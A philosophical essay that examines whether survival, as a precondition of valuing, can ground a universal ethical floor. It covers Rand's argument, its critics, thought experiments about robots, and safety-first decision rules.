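# Survival as a precondition for valuing, and whether it can serve as a universal ethical floor

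## What it means to treat survival as a floor

In ethics, a survival floor is a rule that excludes any action which puts the agent's prospects of survival below a set minimum. The rule leaves all other actions open and does not rank them. It is based on the observation that people can act on what they care about, whether raising children or proving theorems, only while they are alive. Some conclude that every acceptable action must meet a survival condition, even though survival need not be the purpose of acting and need not be maximized. Getting from the observation to that conclusion requires answering several disputed questions in ethics and in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

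An agent here is anything that acts for the sake of a goal. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, explains the ethics of Ayn Rand, the novelist and philosopher who argued that the concept of value depends on the concept of life. Moen defines a value as whatever an agent acts to gain or keep, a valuer as the agent who does so, and valuing as the activity itself. By these definitions, a cat chasing a mouse is a valuer, and so is the mouse. A thing can be valued without being good. Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, notes that saying John values equality means only that John wants it or thinks it good, and John could be wrong. The argument for a survival floor starts from valuing as something agents do and leaves open whether the things they value are worth valuing.

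A precondition is something without which another thing cannot occur. Oxygen is a precondition of both a lit birthday candle and a house fire, so a precondition need not be good or bad. Philosophers often use this word when they discuss survival. For example, Raz (2001), in *The value of staying alive*, describes life as a precondition of good but denies that it is unconditionally good.

A floor is a minimum that must be met, while a maximand is a quantity that a rule tells an agent to make as large as possible. A university that requires 40% for a pass sets a floor, but a student who wants the highest mark of the year treats the mark as a maximand. Survival can be either. *There is only one goal or drive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to making it the maximand. The post describes self-perpetuation as the "final goal" of living things and their other behaviour as either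 contributing to it or tending to die out. This is mainly a claim about which organisms persist, and it becomes an ethical rule only if someone adds that agents ought to aim at persisting.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the case for a universal survival floor looks like this:

1. An agent can value or pursue things only while it is alive.
2. So every agent that values anything has a reason to stay alive.
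3. So an action is acceptable only if it keeps the agent alive.
4. So the same limit holds for all agents that value anything.

The opening claim, the dependence premise, describes how valuing works and recommends nothing. Critics can question whether "alive" is the right word, or whether existing in some other form would be enough. Several critics have accepted the premise but rejected all the claims that come after it.

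The bridging step goes from the dependence premise to a reason for staying alive, and it is the first claim about what anyone has reason to do. The American philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Rand's version of this step. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a blog post written against Nozick, summarises his objection. Even if only living things can have values, it does not follow that life is a value. That conclusion needs a further premise, that having values is itself valuable, so that whatever makes it possible is valuable too. But nobody would value a cure for cancer if nobody ever got cancer. Cancer is therefore a precondition of valuing the cure, and by the same reasoning cancer would be valuable. The analogy weakens the assumption that whatever a valuable activity requires is also valuable, but it does not affect the dependence premise.

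Moen stops at this point. He accepts that life makes values possible and that values exist only in relation to living agents, but argues that these facts together do not establish life as the ultimate value. Huemer reaches a similar conclusion by rewriting Rand's argument as thirteen numbered lines and adding the premises she left unstated. One of them is that everyone should always do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself. Huemer argues that without this premise, the argument cannot reach a conclusion about what anyone should do, and that with it, the argument assumes the egoism it was supposed to prove. A survival floor needs a weaker conclusion than Rand's, but it also needs a premise about what people should do.

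The bridging step can also hold when the dependence premise fails. Someone who thinks the dead can go on valuing things might still have a reason to stay alive because a friend needs looking after.

Suppose everyone does have a reason to stay alive. The third line turns that reason into a limit, which is a large change, because reasons ordinarily compete. I may have a reason to stay at home tonight and a better one to go out. Nathaniel Branden, a close associate of Rand's, held that anyone who acts while refusing to take life as the standard of value falls into contradiction. Moen grants for the sake of argument that every agent who acts must value life to some extent, but replies that nothing stronger follows. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only ultimate good, can value life passionately and still rank it below pleasure. Moen is arguing against the thesis that life is the ultimate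 value, but his objection applies equally to a floor, because valuing one's life somewhat does not forbid risking it. A usable floor also has to name a risk threshold, the highest probability of death it allows, since hardly any action guarantees survival and people die even crossing the road.

The last line extends the limit to everybody, which could mean either that each agent has a floor under its own life or that each agent must respect the floor under every life. The first claim rests on agent-relative reasons, such as my reason to preserve my own life, while the second needs agent-neutral reasons, which everyone shares. Huemer shows that the first claim does not establish the second. If Smith's life is an end in itself only for Smith, then Jones has so far no reason not to use or sacrifice Smith for Jones's benefit. H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher, treated survival as a minimum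 aim that people living together can generally be assumed to have, but the fact that each person has this aim for himself does not show that he owes a duty to the others.

The extension can also fail because it may not cover everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), Rand's ethics contains "no duty to survive". Its requirements bind only those who choose to live, so a floor based on that choice would have no basis for a person who has not made it.

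### Three options and three rules

To see how a survival floor affects a decision, suppose a climber can stay in camp (A), take a known ridge (B) or attempt an unclimbed face (C). The worth of each option is whatever the climber would gain from it, on any scale, and it drops to zero if the climber dies. An option's expected worth is that gain multiplied by the chance of surviving.

| Option | Chance of survival | Worth if the climber lives | Expected worth | Meets a 95% floor |
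|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: camp | 99.9% | 10 | 9.99 | yes |
| B: ridge | 99% | 60 | 59.4 | yes |
| C: face | 60% | 110 | 66 | no |

A climber who only maximizes the chance of survival stays in camp, which is 0.9 percentage points safer than the ridge but has one-sixth of the worth. A climber who only maximizes expected worth attempts the face. A climber who sets a floor of 95% on the chance of survival, then picks the remaining option with the highest expected worth, takes the ridge.

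Counting death as zero builds the dependence premise into the sum, because a dead climber gets nothing out of any option. C still has the highest expected worth, even after subtracting 40% of 110 for the chance of death. So the fact that death ends all pursuit does not by itself rule out C. Anyone who wants to exclude C needs a further reason, which must come from the second and third lines of the argument.

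The floor also does not select the ridge by itself. It rules out C but permits both camp and the ridge, so the climber needs a second rule, and the answer depends on which rule that is. "Take the safest of the permitted options" leads back to camp, which makes the floor pointless, since a survival maximiser would have gone there anyway. "Take any permitted option worth at least 50" leads to the ridge. Tossing a coin between the two is also consistent with the floor.

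Economists who study risk have for decades used the name "safety first" for both kinds of rule. *Incorporating Safety-First Constraints in Linear Programming Production Models* (Atwood, Watts and colleagues, 1988) describes both. A. D. Roy proposed minimising the probability that income falls below some critical level. This makes safety the thing to maximise, and would keep the climber in camp. Lester Telser proposed maximising expected income as long as the probability of a very low income stays under a limit. This makes safety a floor and uses expected income to choose among the options that meet it, so the climber would go up the ridge.

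*Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) writes the Telser type of rule for an investor as maximise E(W) subject to Pr(W < s) ≤ α, where E(W) is expected final wealth, s is the level of wealth that counts as survival, and α is the highest admissible probability of ruin. The climber's floor has the same form, with α at 5%, though the comparison is imperfect because a bankrupt can start again. Both s and α are inputs, so somebody has to decide what counts as surviving and how much risk is too much, and those decisions can change which option is best. With a floor at 99.5%, the ridge is ruled out and only camp remains. With a floor at 60%, the face is allowed and becomes the best option.

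A floor can also rule out every option. In one of Arzac's worked cases, with two risky assets, no portfolio brings the probability of ruin below 35%, so an investor with a stricter cap has no permitted choice. Likewise, a 95% survival floor leaves no permitted choice for a patient who faces a one-in-ten risk of death with any treatment or with none.

### Floors, weights, rights and ideals

A survival floor excludes any option that is too dangerous, however large the reward. Giving survival a great deal of weight doesn't, because a large enough reward can outweigh the danger. Suppose the climber has no floor but counts death as a loss of 20 instead of as zero. The ridge then comes to 59.2 and the face to 58, so the climber takes the ridge, which is also the choice under the floor. If the worth of the face rises from 110 to 113, the face comes to 59.8 and the climber takes it. The 95% floor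 would still exclude the face at 113, or even at a million. Increasing the weight doesn't turn it into a floor either. Once the climber counts death as a loss of more than 5,490, camp beats the ridge, and the climber starts to choose as a survival maximiser would.

A floor on survival is in one respect more lenient than a weight on death. Survival chances of 99.9% and 95.1% both pass the floor, and the difference between them affects the choice only through the second rule. With a weight on death, every additional bit of risk counts against an option.

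Arzac identifies a theoretical problem with refusing trade-offs. Under a fixed cap on the probability of ruin, no gain in expected wealth, however large, can make up for slightly exceeding the cap. This contradicts two axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. One is continuity, which says roughly that a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a clear preference. An investor who accepts the axioms and cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin has to use a weighted penalty for ruin, and Arzac advises that investor not to fix the cap in advance. I think a defender of the survival floor can reply that the floor is meant to rule out trade-offs, and that continuity should be rejected where death is concerned. But the defender then has to explain why a 5% risk of death is acceptable for a modest gain when a 5.1% risk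 is unacceptable for any gain.

A floor has more in common with a right, at least as Nozick understood rights. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain his distinction between rights as goals, whose observance one tries to maximize, and rights as side-constraints, which limit what one may do in pursuing any goal. If rights are side-constraints, a sheriff may not violate an innocent person's rights even where doing so would produce more good overall. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) points out that a morality of constraints denies that people must always bring about the best outcome, even when "best" means the greatest overall fulfilment of rights. A survival floor is a constraint in this sense. But while my right to life restricts what other people may do to me and ordinarily leaves me free to risk my own life, a survival floor restricts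 those risks too. The climber who attempts the face therefore breaches the floor without violating anyone's right to life.

A floor also differs from an ideal, which people approach by degrees and may fall short of without doing wrong. The ideal most often confused with survival is flourishing, or living well as opposed to merely continuing to live. Huemer accuses Rand of this confusion. Her argument begins with literal existence and non-existence, but the standard later becomes "man qua man", the life proper to a rational being. Huemer objects that an argument about not dying cannot support a conclusion about living in that fuller way. The same restriction applies to a survival floor. If the case for it rests on the fact that the dead pursue nothing, then it protects only being alive, and a miserable life meets the standard as well as a happy one.

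That leads to one of the two standing objections, that a floor does not tell anyone which outcomes are good, because the value of life itself and the value of what a life contains are separate questions, as Lee argues in *The Neutrality of Life*. The other objection is that a floor seems to condemn self-sacrifice. If a parent goes into a burning house for a child with an even chance of surviving, that chance is further below 95% than the climber's.

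## Whether valuing depends on staying alive

The dependence premise is that an agent can value or pursue things only while it is alive. This may seem too obvious to need an argument, but Rand (1961) gave one because she hoped to derive a standard of good and evil from the fact that living things can die. She made it in *The Objectivist Ethics*, a paper for a symposium at the University of Wisconsin. A survival floor can use only part of her argument.

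### Rand's derivation

Before asking which values people should hold, Rand asks why they need any. Her answer goes roughly like this:

1. Since a value is what an agent acts to gain or keep, a thing can have value only to someone and for some purpose.
2. An agent can act for a goal only if it faces an alternative, meaning that what it does can make a difference to what happens.
3. The basic alternative is to exist or not to exist, and only living things face it. Matter changes its form but never goes out of existence. Life is a process of "self-sustaining and self-generated action", and an organism that stops acting in the ways its life requires will die.
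4. So only living things can have values, and things can be good or bad only for living things.
5. A chain of means has to end in something that the agent seeks for itself. For an organism this is its own life, so whatever furthers its life is good and whatever threatens its life is bad.

Rand supports the claim that only living things can have values by asking her audience to imagine "an immortal, indestructible robot". It moves and acts, but nothing can change, damage or destroy it. She argues that such a robot would have nothing to gain or lose and could not regard anything as for or against it, so it could have no interests or goals.

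The derivation contains three claims that are easy to run together:

- Only living things can value anything.
- Things can be good or bad only for living things.
- All valuing is for the sake of life.

Someone can consistently accept one of these without accepting the others. For example, it may be that only living things can value, even though some of what they value, such as an old song, does nothing for their survival. Moen adds that Rand thought people should value, or have reason to value, only what promotes their lives. She did not think people in fact value only what keeps them alive, since some people kill themselves.

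A survival floor needs something like the claim that only living things can value. It works better without the further claim that all valuing is for the sake of life. If that were true, survival would be the thing to maximize, and a climber would have no reason to risk leaving camp.

### The indestructible robot

Rand's robot is an odd example to use in defence of the dependence premise, because the robot will always exist. If it has no values, that can't be because it has stopped existing. The example bears on whether an agent must be able to die in order to value things. The floor depends on the claim that an agent must still exist in order to value things, which someone could accept while thinking Rand is wrong about the robot.

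Huemer thinks Rand is wrong, and he objects that her robot example leaves out the details that matter. He agrees that a robot without consciousness would have no values, but says its lack of consciousness would explain why. Similarly, a conscious robot with no feelings, desires or moral beliefs would have no values because it lacked those things. If the robot does have them, he sees no reason to deny that it values something. He imagines an immortal robot that loves several people, has a passion for classical music and wants philosophical knowledge. It is hard to believe that nothing would matter to it. He also points out that if immortality alone rules out values, Rand did not need to add that nothing can change the robot, and that a robot which nothing could change would not be able to move.

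Moen reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two robots. One will be destroyed unless it acts in certain ways, but it feels nothing. Moen describes its activities as "moving stuff around" and doubts that continuing to exist would be of any value to it, because it would not care. The other robot cannot cease to exist but has the full range of human emotions. It would be very sad if its house burned down, so it seems to have a reason not to burn it down. If Moen is right about both robots, being destructible is neither necessary nor sufficient for having values.

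Nozick had raised another objection in a 1971 article. According to Conjectures and Refutations, he asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it. Suppose a machine worked to keep a distant forest growing, although nothing that happened to the forest would affect the machine. If the machine counts as valuing the forest, an agent can have values even when it has nothing at stake. Nozick also asked why Rand's robot could not read her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and act on them.

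Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of Rand's, answered Nozick in a 1977 letter published on Check Your Premises, the blog of the Ayn Rand Society. His short answer is that one argument that would convince the robot is that it cannot have values. His longer answer concerns what makes something a goal. Suppose the robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it walks. Binswanger thinks that, leaving aside what its designers wanted, nothing could make the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect, because neither outcome matters to the robot. He compares this with a heartbeat, an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel. The heart both circulates blood and makes sounds, and Binswanger argues that we call circulation its function partly because circulation benefits the organism's life and the sounds do not.

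But we could also tell a goal from an effect by scattering the stones, sweeping away the footprints and watching what the robot does. If it gathers the stones again, going around any obstacle, and never replaces the footprints, it was aiming at the piles. Binswanger could reply that a thermostat also corrects the temperature of a room and yet values nothing. That seems right, but the reason is probably that a thermostat does not care how warm the room is, which is the kind of explanation Huemer and Moen give. The reason cannot be that a thermostat is indestructible, because it can break.

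Binswanger also says that Rand's robot cannot feel pleasure or pain, because nothing can affect it. This defends her verdict that the robot has no values, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the example then shows only that a thing has no values if nothing can harm or destroy it, not that non-living things have none. Real robots break down, sometimes because of their own malfunctions, and then cannot perform their function well. The encyclopedia concludes that they can have values in a straightforward sense. It suggests that Rand could instead say that a thing's values depend on what it needs to function well, and that the function of living things is to survive. She would then keep her view of living things but give up the claim that only they have values.

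Some Objectivists, as Rand's followers call themselves, distrust examples like these. Conjectures and Refutations notes that an indestructible robot would break the laws of physics, and Binswanger complains that philosophers can use science fiction to demolish any position. He may have a point about method, but the indestructible robot is Rand's own example, so it proves nothing either if such cases prove nothing.

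Rand's remaining claim is that only living things face the alternative of existing or not existing. Huemer objects that a house he saw burn down no longer exists either. Its matter still exists, but so does the matter of a dead animal. Perhaps Rand meant that the existence of living things depends on what they do. Huemer replies that a storm cloud also lasts only as long as it keeps absorbing water vapour, and that it would be absurd to conclude that lasting longer is good for the cloud. Conjectures and Refutations answers that living things, unlike rocks, can have problems. This is more promising, but having a problem seems to require that something matters to you, and it is not obvious that anything matters to an amoeba.

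With a small correction, the dependence premise says that an agent must exist and have whatever abilities valuing involves. As far as anyone has established, human beings meet those conditions only while they are alive, so the word "alive" is harmless in most discussions of human survival. It does not fit Moen's immortal robot, which wants its house but was never alive in the biological sense.

### Moore's beautiful world

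Even if only living things can value, something could still be good without being good for a living thing. Moen mentions the standard example, from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that a beautiful world has value in itself and would keep it even if nobody were there to benefit from its beauty.

Rand would have called this a "stolen concept", her name for using a concept while ignoring the facts that give it meaning. Moen explains that, for Rand, talking about value where there are no lives is like talking about libraries where there are no books, or funerals where there are no deaths. She thought people form the concept of value by watching living things pursue goals, and that the concept has no meaning apart from living things.

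The comparison works only if "good" always means "good for someone", in the way that "library" always implies books. Moore denied this, and Huemer objects that Rand assumes it without argument. Someone who says it is good that intelligent life exists on Earth may mean that it is simply good, not that it is good for the speaker. The origin of a concept also doesn't settle how far it extends. People presumably learned about numbers by counting sheep and fingers, but there are numbers far larger than any they counted.

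Huemer also questions Rand's link between value and choice. If you were certain to receive a million dollars tomorrow whatever you did, you would face no alternative, yet the money would still seem good. Huemer suspects that Rand confused what is good with what one ought to choose. It makes no sense to tell people to choose what they cannot avoid, but they can still be glad of it.

Moore's view has its own difficulties. In *Survival is the Ultimate End*, Ho (2017) imagines a debate between an ecologist and a follower of Aristotle. The ecologist suggests that the universe would seem less valuable if all the beautiful mountains on Earth disappeared. The Aristotelian asks how anyone could find out which things have this kind of value. Moore's thought experiment is also flawed because anyone who pictures his world is in a sense looking at it, so the feeling that the world is good may come from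 imagining the view.

This dispute does not affect the dependence premise, because nobody in Moore's world values anything. But Moore's view does affect what people can conclude from the premise. If he is right, the death of every valuer would end valuing but not value, so "nothing good can happen after I die" would not follow from "I can pursue nothing after I die".

### Whether all valuing is for the sake of life

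Rand calls existence or non-existence the fundamental alternative. Huemer agrees in one sense, since a person who does not exist has no other choices to make. But he denies that settling this alternative settles the others. A student has to be alive to choose between law and medicine, but being alive does not determine which she should choose.

The philosopher Eric Mack made a related objection, which Check Your Premises quotes from an earlier version of the Stanford entry. Even if the concept of value depends on the concept of life, a person could consistently treat survival as a means to a certain kind of life, such as one devoted to God, the common good or the environment.

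Binswanger had already considered a similar objection in his letter, that someone could do enough to stay alive and then spend their spare time on something unrelated to survival. He replies that there is no spare time where life is concerned, because every pursuit uses time and energy and so either helps keep the person alive or makes survival harder. As he puts it, "whatever behavior is not for it, is against it." He adds that one can identify something as a value only by relating it to the needs of one's life.

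Binswanger may be right that almost everything people do affects their survival, but that does not make survival their purpose, as his own example of the footprints shows. Practising the piano wears out the carpet, but nobody practises for that reason. The other part of his reply makes the claim true by definition. A composer who gives up sleep to finish a symphony would count as valuing it only if it helped to keep her alive, which is not what people ordinarily mean by valuing something.

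Moen offers two cases in which survival is not at stake. In one, you are about to have an operation and can buy an anaesthetic for $5. Without it, the nurses will strap you down, the surgeon will wear earplugs, and the operation will go just as well, with no lasting psychological harm. You clearly have a reason to buy it, even though it won't affect your survival. In the other, you will be executed tomorrow and can choose between a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days. If all valuing were for the sake of life, you should choose crucifixion.

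An Objectivist could reply that these cases are about pain, and that pain exists to protect life. Rand notes that children born unable to feel pain do not survive for long, because they cannot discover what injures them. This may well explain why people feel pain, but it does not follow that the patient buying the anaesthetic wants it in order to survive.

### What biology adds

The idea that survival lies behind everything we want is older than evolutionary biology. Baruch Spinoza, in his *Ethics* of 1677, held that each thing strives, as far as it can by its own power, to persist in its being, and that this striving is its essence. He also held that we judge things good because we want them, rather than the other way around. Together, these claims make the striving to persist the source of all our judgments of value. Spinoza therefore had to explain why some people kill themselves, and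 he argued that external causes overpower them.

Spinoza held that stones strive to persist just as people do, so this striving cannot explain why people value things and stones do not. It is also not obvious that everything strives to persist, since a lit candle uses itself up.

Ho defends the narrower view that survival is the only ultimate end of every living thing. By survival he means the process by which a living thing sustains itself, whatever form that takes. He argues against the Aristotelian view that the end of a living thing is to be a good member of its species, using the example of a rabbit that grows wings. If the wings helped her find food, she would be an abnormal rabbit but would be doing better as a living thing.

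To test which ends belong to a living thing as such, Ho imagines a single organism that comes into existence in an otherwise empty universe, with no species, partner, offspring or ecosystem. He argues that it still has an end, which must have something to do with being alive, and that survival is the obvious candidate. Other proposed ends, such as reproducing or helping others, depend on facts outside the organism, so he concludes that they are not ends of a living thing. If the organism built pyramids out of asteroids, that would not be one of its ends either.

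The thought experiment is less decisive than Ho supposes. A bacterium reproduces by dividing and needs no partner, so a lone organism in empty space could have a built-in tendency to reproduce as well as one to sustain itself. It might lack the nutrients to divide, but it might also lack the nutrients to survive, and Ho thinks survival is its end even if it will die within seconds. He would need some other reason to count survival as its end but not reproduction.

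Evolutionary theory gives reproduction a more important role than survival. Elżanowski (2024), in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Values*, dates the first values to about 3.5 billion years ago, when molecules that could copy themselves with heritable variation appeared. Natural selection favoured whatever copied itself most successfully. Factors that helped copying had positive biological value and factors that hindered it had negative value, even though nothing at the time could recognise either. Elżanowski criticises the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio for treating homeostasis, the stable internal state that keeps an organism healthy, as the final goal. Elżanowski regards it as only an interim goal, because organisms allow disturbances to that state when these improve their chances of reproducing. The Stanford entry makes a similar point against Rand, that animals of many species risk their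 lives to reproduce or to protect their young.

Elżanowski separates goals that natural selection maintains automatically from goals that a subject sets. He thinks that most organisms, including most invertebrates, have only the automatic kind and do not value anything. In vertebrates, selection turned biological gains and losses into good and bad experiences. Injury came to be felt as pain, lack of food as hunger, and the benefit of helping relatives as warm family feelings. Animals then began to seek the good experiences for their own sake. Some adult mammals and birds play with no clear reproductive benefit, and people pursue goals that lead them to have fewer children. Elżanowski admits that nobody knows how physical events in a brain produce an experience that feels good or bad. The distinction between the two kinds of goal does not depend on knowing this.

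If he is right, Rand and Ho have confused automatic goals with the goals a subject sets. An amoeba's functions are automatic, so they are not evidence about what a subject values. The dependence premise is about subjects, and it is true of them because a subject has to exist to set goals. This would be so whatever natural selection had favoured.

Facts about function also leave open what an agent should do. The Stanford entry points out that something's origin does not determine its ultimate goal. Sexual desire exists because of reproduction, but that does not mean people should act on it only when they want children, and Rand did not believe they should. If biological functions did create duties, the main duty would be to leave as many descendants as possible. People would sometimes have to die to fulfill it, which would make biological function a strange foundation for a survival floor.

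Rand thought she could get from facts about living things to conclusions about what they ought to do, and Huemer thinks she went wrong in her use of the word "goal". In a note that appears in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Life* entry, she explains that when she calls an organism's automatic functions goal-directed, she means only that they result in the organism's staying alive, not that they have a purpose. Huemer replies that rain results in muddy ground, but nobody thinks that mud is the cloud's goal or that it is good for the cloud. He accuses Rand of moving from the claim that something causes a result to the claim that the result is good.

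Roderick Long, a philosopher at Auburn University who is more sympathetic to Rand, tries to close the gap in Cato Unbound's *Biology and Interests* (2010). He agrees that I can recognise what is good for a virus without caring about it, but argues that I cannot take this attitude to what is good for me, because I cannot step outside my own perspective. He compares this to saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", which is incoherent even though I can sensibly say that it is raining and somebody else doesn't believe it. Long appeals to biology because people can be wrong about what is worth wanting. He thinks something independent of their wants must make them wrong, and that it has to be found in the facts about life.

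Long may be right that I cannot be indifferent to what is good for me, but that does not settle whether a longer life is good for me. The prisoner in Moen's example could coherently say, "Crucifixion would keep me alive for two more days, and I don't want it." Long himself prefers the strand in Rand's thought on which the goal is to live in a distinctively human way rather than merely to survive.

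### The gap in time

Even if everyone accepted the dependence premise, it would also be too weak to support an argument for staying alive. It says only that an agent who values something at a given time exists at that time. If a woman values something on Monday, it follows that she exists on Monday, but nothing follows about whether she exists on Tuesday. An argument for staying alive needs a connection between valuing something at one time and existing at a later time.

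The gap matters because people often value things that will happen after they are dead. They make wills, buy life insurance and plant oaks that will take a century to mature. A woman who plants an oak may want it to grow whether or not she ever sits under it, even though she will get nothing out of it once she is dead. In this respect she resembles Nozick's machine, which values something that will never affect it.

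Rand's own novel *Atlas Shrugged* contains an example. Its hero, John Galt, promises to kill himself if his enemies torture Dagny, the woman he loves, to control him. In the discussion reproduced in Conjectures and Refutations, Elliot Temple explains that Galt's death would stop the torture by removing the reason for it. Galt's death would therefore bring about something he values, the end of Dagny's torture, after he is no longer alive.

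Pursuing something, unlike valuing it, usually takes time and often depends on a particular person. A father who wants to bring up his six-year-old daughter himself needs to live about twelve more years. A mathematician halfway through a proof that only she understands has to live long enough to finish it, or at least to explain it to a colleague. A donor who wants to leave her house to a hospital has to live until she has signed the will. The dependence premise therefore holds only for projects, where an agent must last as long as its own part in the project requires.

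This is weaker than the claim that anyone who values anything must go on living, but it still connects survival to what people care about, in a way that varies from one project to another. Some goals include the agent's own presence. A grandfather who wants to hear his granddaughter play in a concert next spring has to be alive then. If he only wants her to have lessons, he can pay for them now, and he doesn't need to be alive when she takes them.

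Most people have several projects at once, so they have to stay alive until the last one can continue without them. They also tend to start new projects before finishing the old ones, and a friendship or a marriage has no finishing date. For people like this, the surviving premise covers nearly their whole lives. It covers much less for someone whose remaining aims have already been taken over by other people.

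## From a necessary condition to a binding reason

Even if everybody's projects require them to stay alive for a time, as the mathematician's proof does, it doesn't follow that they have a reason to stay alive. There are three main ways to argue that they do. Survival might be a means to people's ends, acting against it might be self-contradictory, or people might have a duty to preserve it because all their other duties depend on it.

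### Survival as a means

If I have a reason to hear a concert in Leeds, I also have a reason to catch the train there. Philosophers say that the reason for the end transmits to the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that philosophers often count fulfilling a precondition as a means, in the way that registering for a conference is a means to attending it. In this broad sense, staying alive is a means to nearly everything people do, even though surviving doesn't by itself achieve those things.

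It matters that survival is a necessary means, one that the end cannot do without, and not a sufficient one, which would be enough by itself. Eating a sandwich is a sufficient means of ending hunger, but so is killing oneself, and it is hard to believe that being hungry gives anyone a reason to do that. Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, reject the liberal principle that people have a reason to take any means to an end they have reason to pursue. The bridging step doesn't need the liberal principle. It can use one of three narrower principles about necessary means, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out roughly as follows:

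- Weak Reasons Necessity: if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have some reason to take the necessary means.
- Strong Reasons Necessity: if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have an equally strong reason to take the necessary means.
- Ought Necessity: if you ought to pursue an end, you ought to take the necessary means.

None of these makes the reason for the means any stronger than the reason for the end, and even Strong Reasons Necessity may go too far. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book. He can review it only if he accepts the commission, but if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write anything. He seems to have less reason to accept than a colleague who would deliver the review. Kiesewetter, however, argues that Procrastinate ought to accept and ought to write the review. If he also ought to decline, he could not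 do everything he ought to do. Green Werkmäster (2019), in *Normative Transmission and Necessary Means*, also defends transmission to means that are necessary but not sufficient.

Survival is always a means of this kind, because staying alive is not enough to finish a book. If Jackson and Pargetter are right, a novelist who will probably never finish her novel has only a weak reason to stay alive for its sake, though she may have many other reasons.

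Some ends give no reason to stay alive. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. Dying at eighty would not frustrate this desire, because the person wanted the clothes only if she was still alive. Bernard Williams called such desires conditional and contrasted them with categorical desires, which do not depend on the prospect of being alive and can therefore give a person a reason to go on living. An agent whose desires were all conditional would value things but have no instrumental reason to survive.

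Philosophers also dispute whether wanting an end is enough to create a reason. Suppose a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. He has a reason to press it according to desire-based theories, which derive reasons from what the agent wants, but presumably not according to value-based theories, which derive them from what is worth wanting. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some principle also directs us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, the madman's ambition does not require him to look after his health.

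Even a person who has a strong reason to stay alive need not aim at it. A dentist who believes she can't remove a tooth without causing pain has to intend to use her instruments, but she doesn't have to intend the pain. Similarly, an author has to intend to write, but she doesn't have to intend to survive the winter. This fits survival as a floor better than survival as something to maximize, since people can pursue other aims without making survival one of them.

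### The author and the child

Suppose an author wants to finish a book, which is worth 100 to her, and to keep her young son alive, which is worth 500. On an ordinary day, staying alive serves both goals, because if she dies she can't finish the book or protect her son. Nothing she cares about would go better if she died, so even a weak reason to live would be enough.

One night the house catches fire with the boy upstairs. The author can reach him and drop him from a window to the neighbours, but she will not get out herself. His grandparents will bring him up. If she stays outside, she keeps the 100 and loses the 500, and if she goes in, the reverse happens. Her son, who that morning was most of her reason to stay alive, is now her reason to go in. Her values and her way of reasoning from ends to means have not changed, but dying is now the better option by 400.

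She doesn't have to be certain that the rescue will work. If it succeeds with probability p and kills her either way, going in is worth 500p, which is more than the 100 for staying outside whenever p is above one in five. If she had only an even chance of finishing the book, staying outside is worth 50, and anything above a one-in-ten chance of saving the boy is enough. The result depends only on the boy mattering more than the book, not on the exact numbers, though a parent may well find these sums grotesque.

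Being useful for every purpose does not make something more important than those purposes. Money, for example, is useful for nearly everything, and people still save it in order to spend it. This is a reply to the objection that survival is no ordinary means because it serves almost every end. Survival does look like the most general of what the political philosopher John Rawls calls primary goods, such as income, liberty and health, which are necessary means "whatever one's system of ends" (quoted in McLeod, 2014, *Absolute Biological Needs*).

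So instrumental reasoning supports a strong default in favour of staying alive. Anyone who proposes to risk their life must name something that would go better as a result, and most of the time they can't. The author in the fire can, but a floor would still exclude her rescue.

A defender of the floor can reply that these sums leave out what is special about death. People can recover from most of their mistakes, as when an author who loses a manuscript starts again, but death is irreversible. It also closes off everything the agent might have come to value later. A list of the author's present ends understates what she would lose by dying, because at sixty she might have taken up astronomy or become devoted to a grandchild.

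That seems right, and it matters most when a person's present ends are a poor guide to her later ones. A nineteen-year-old who has just lost the career she trained for, and can't think of anything else she wants, has very good reason to expect that she will want other things later. The instrumental argument alone gives her little reason to stay alive, because it starts from the ends she has now, but the point about irreversibility gives her a reason to wait.

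For the author, though, it only changes the calculation. If the values she has yet to discover are worth V on average, staying outside is worth 100 + V, and going in is still better if V is below 400. Her son also has values to discover, probably more than she does, and his death would be just as irreversible as hers.

V can also be small. Moen imagines a man with a disease that will kill him in two years but cause no pain until the last few days. A medicine would give him two or three more months, but it would cost 75% of his salary and make him constantly nauseous. Moen thinks the man should refuse it if the poverty and nausea are bad enough, even though he might discover something wonderful in those months. Few people would call his refusal a mistake.

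It is also unclear whether a value I don't yet hold can give me a reason now. On the desire-based theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, reasons depend on the agent's present desires, so astronomy gives the author a reason only if she already wants to keep such possibilities open. On a value-based theory, it can give her a reason even if she lacks that desire. But on such a theory, the worth of her son's life would presumably also give her a reason to go back into the house.

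### The choice to live

A reason that no longer holds in a fire can't serve as a fixed limit, and several of Rand's followers have looked for something firmer in her account of the choice to live. Rand wrote that her morality rests on "a single choice: to live", and that ethics is a guide to carrying it out for those who make it. She added, "If he does not choose to live, nature will take its course." As Moen reads her, this choice comes before morality and before reasons for action, so it can't be moral or rational.

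That seems to let people out of morality altogether. Douglas Rasmussen, a philosopher sympathetic to Rand, worried that someone could "opt out of the 'moral game'" simply by choosing differently. We don't normally accept "I chose otherwise" as an excuse for breaking an obligation. Darryl Wright, another scholar of Rand's ethics, gives the example of suicide terrorists, who can hardly be described as choosing to live, though it is hard to accept that they therefore have no moral obligations.

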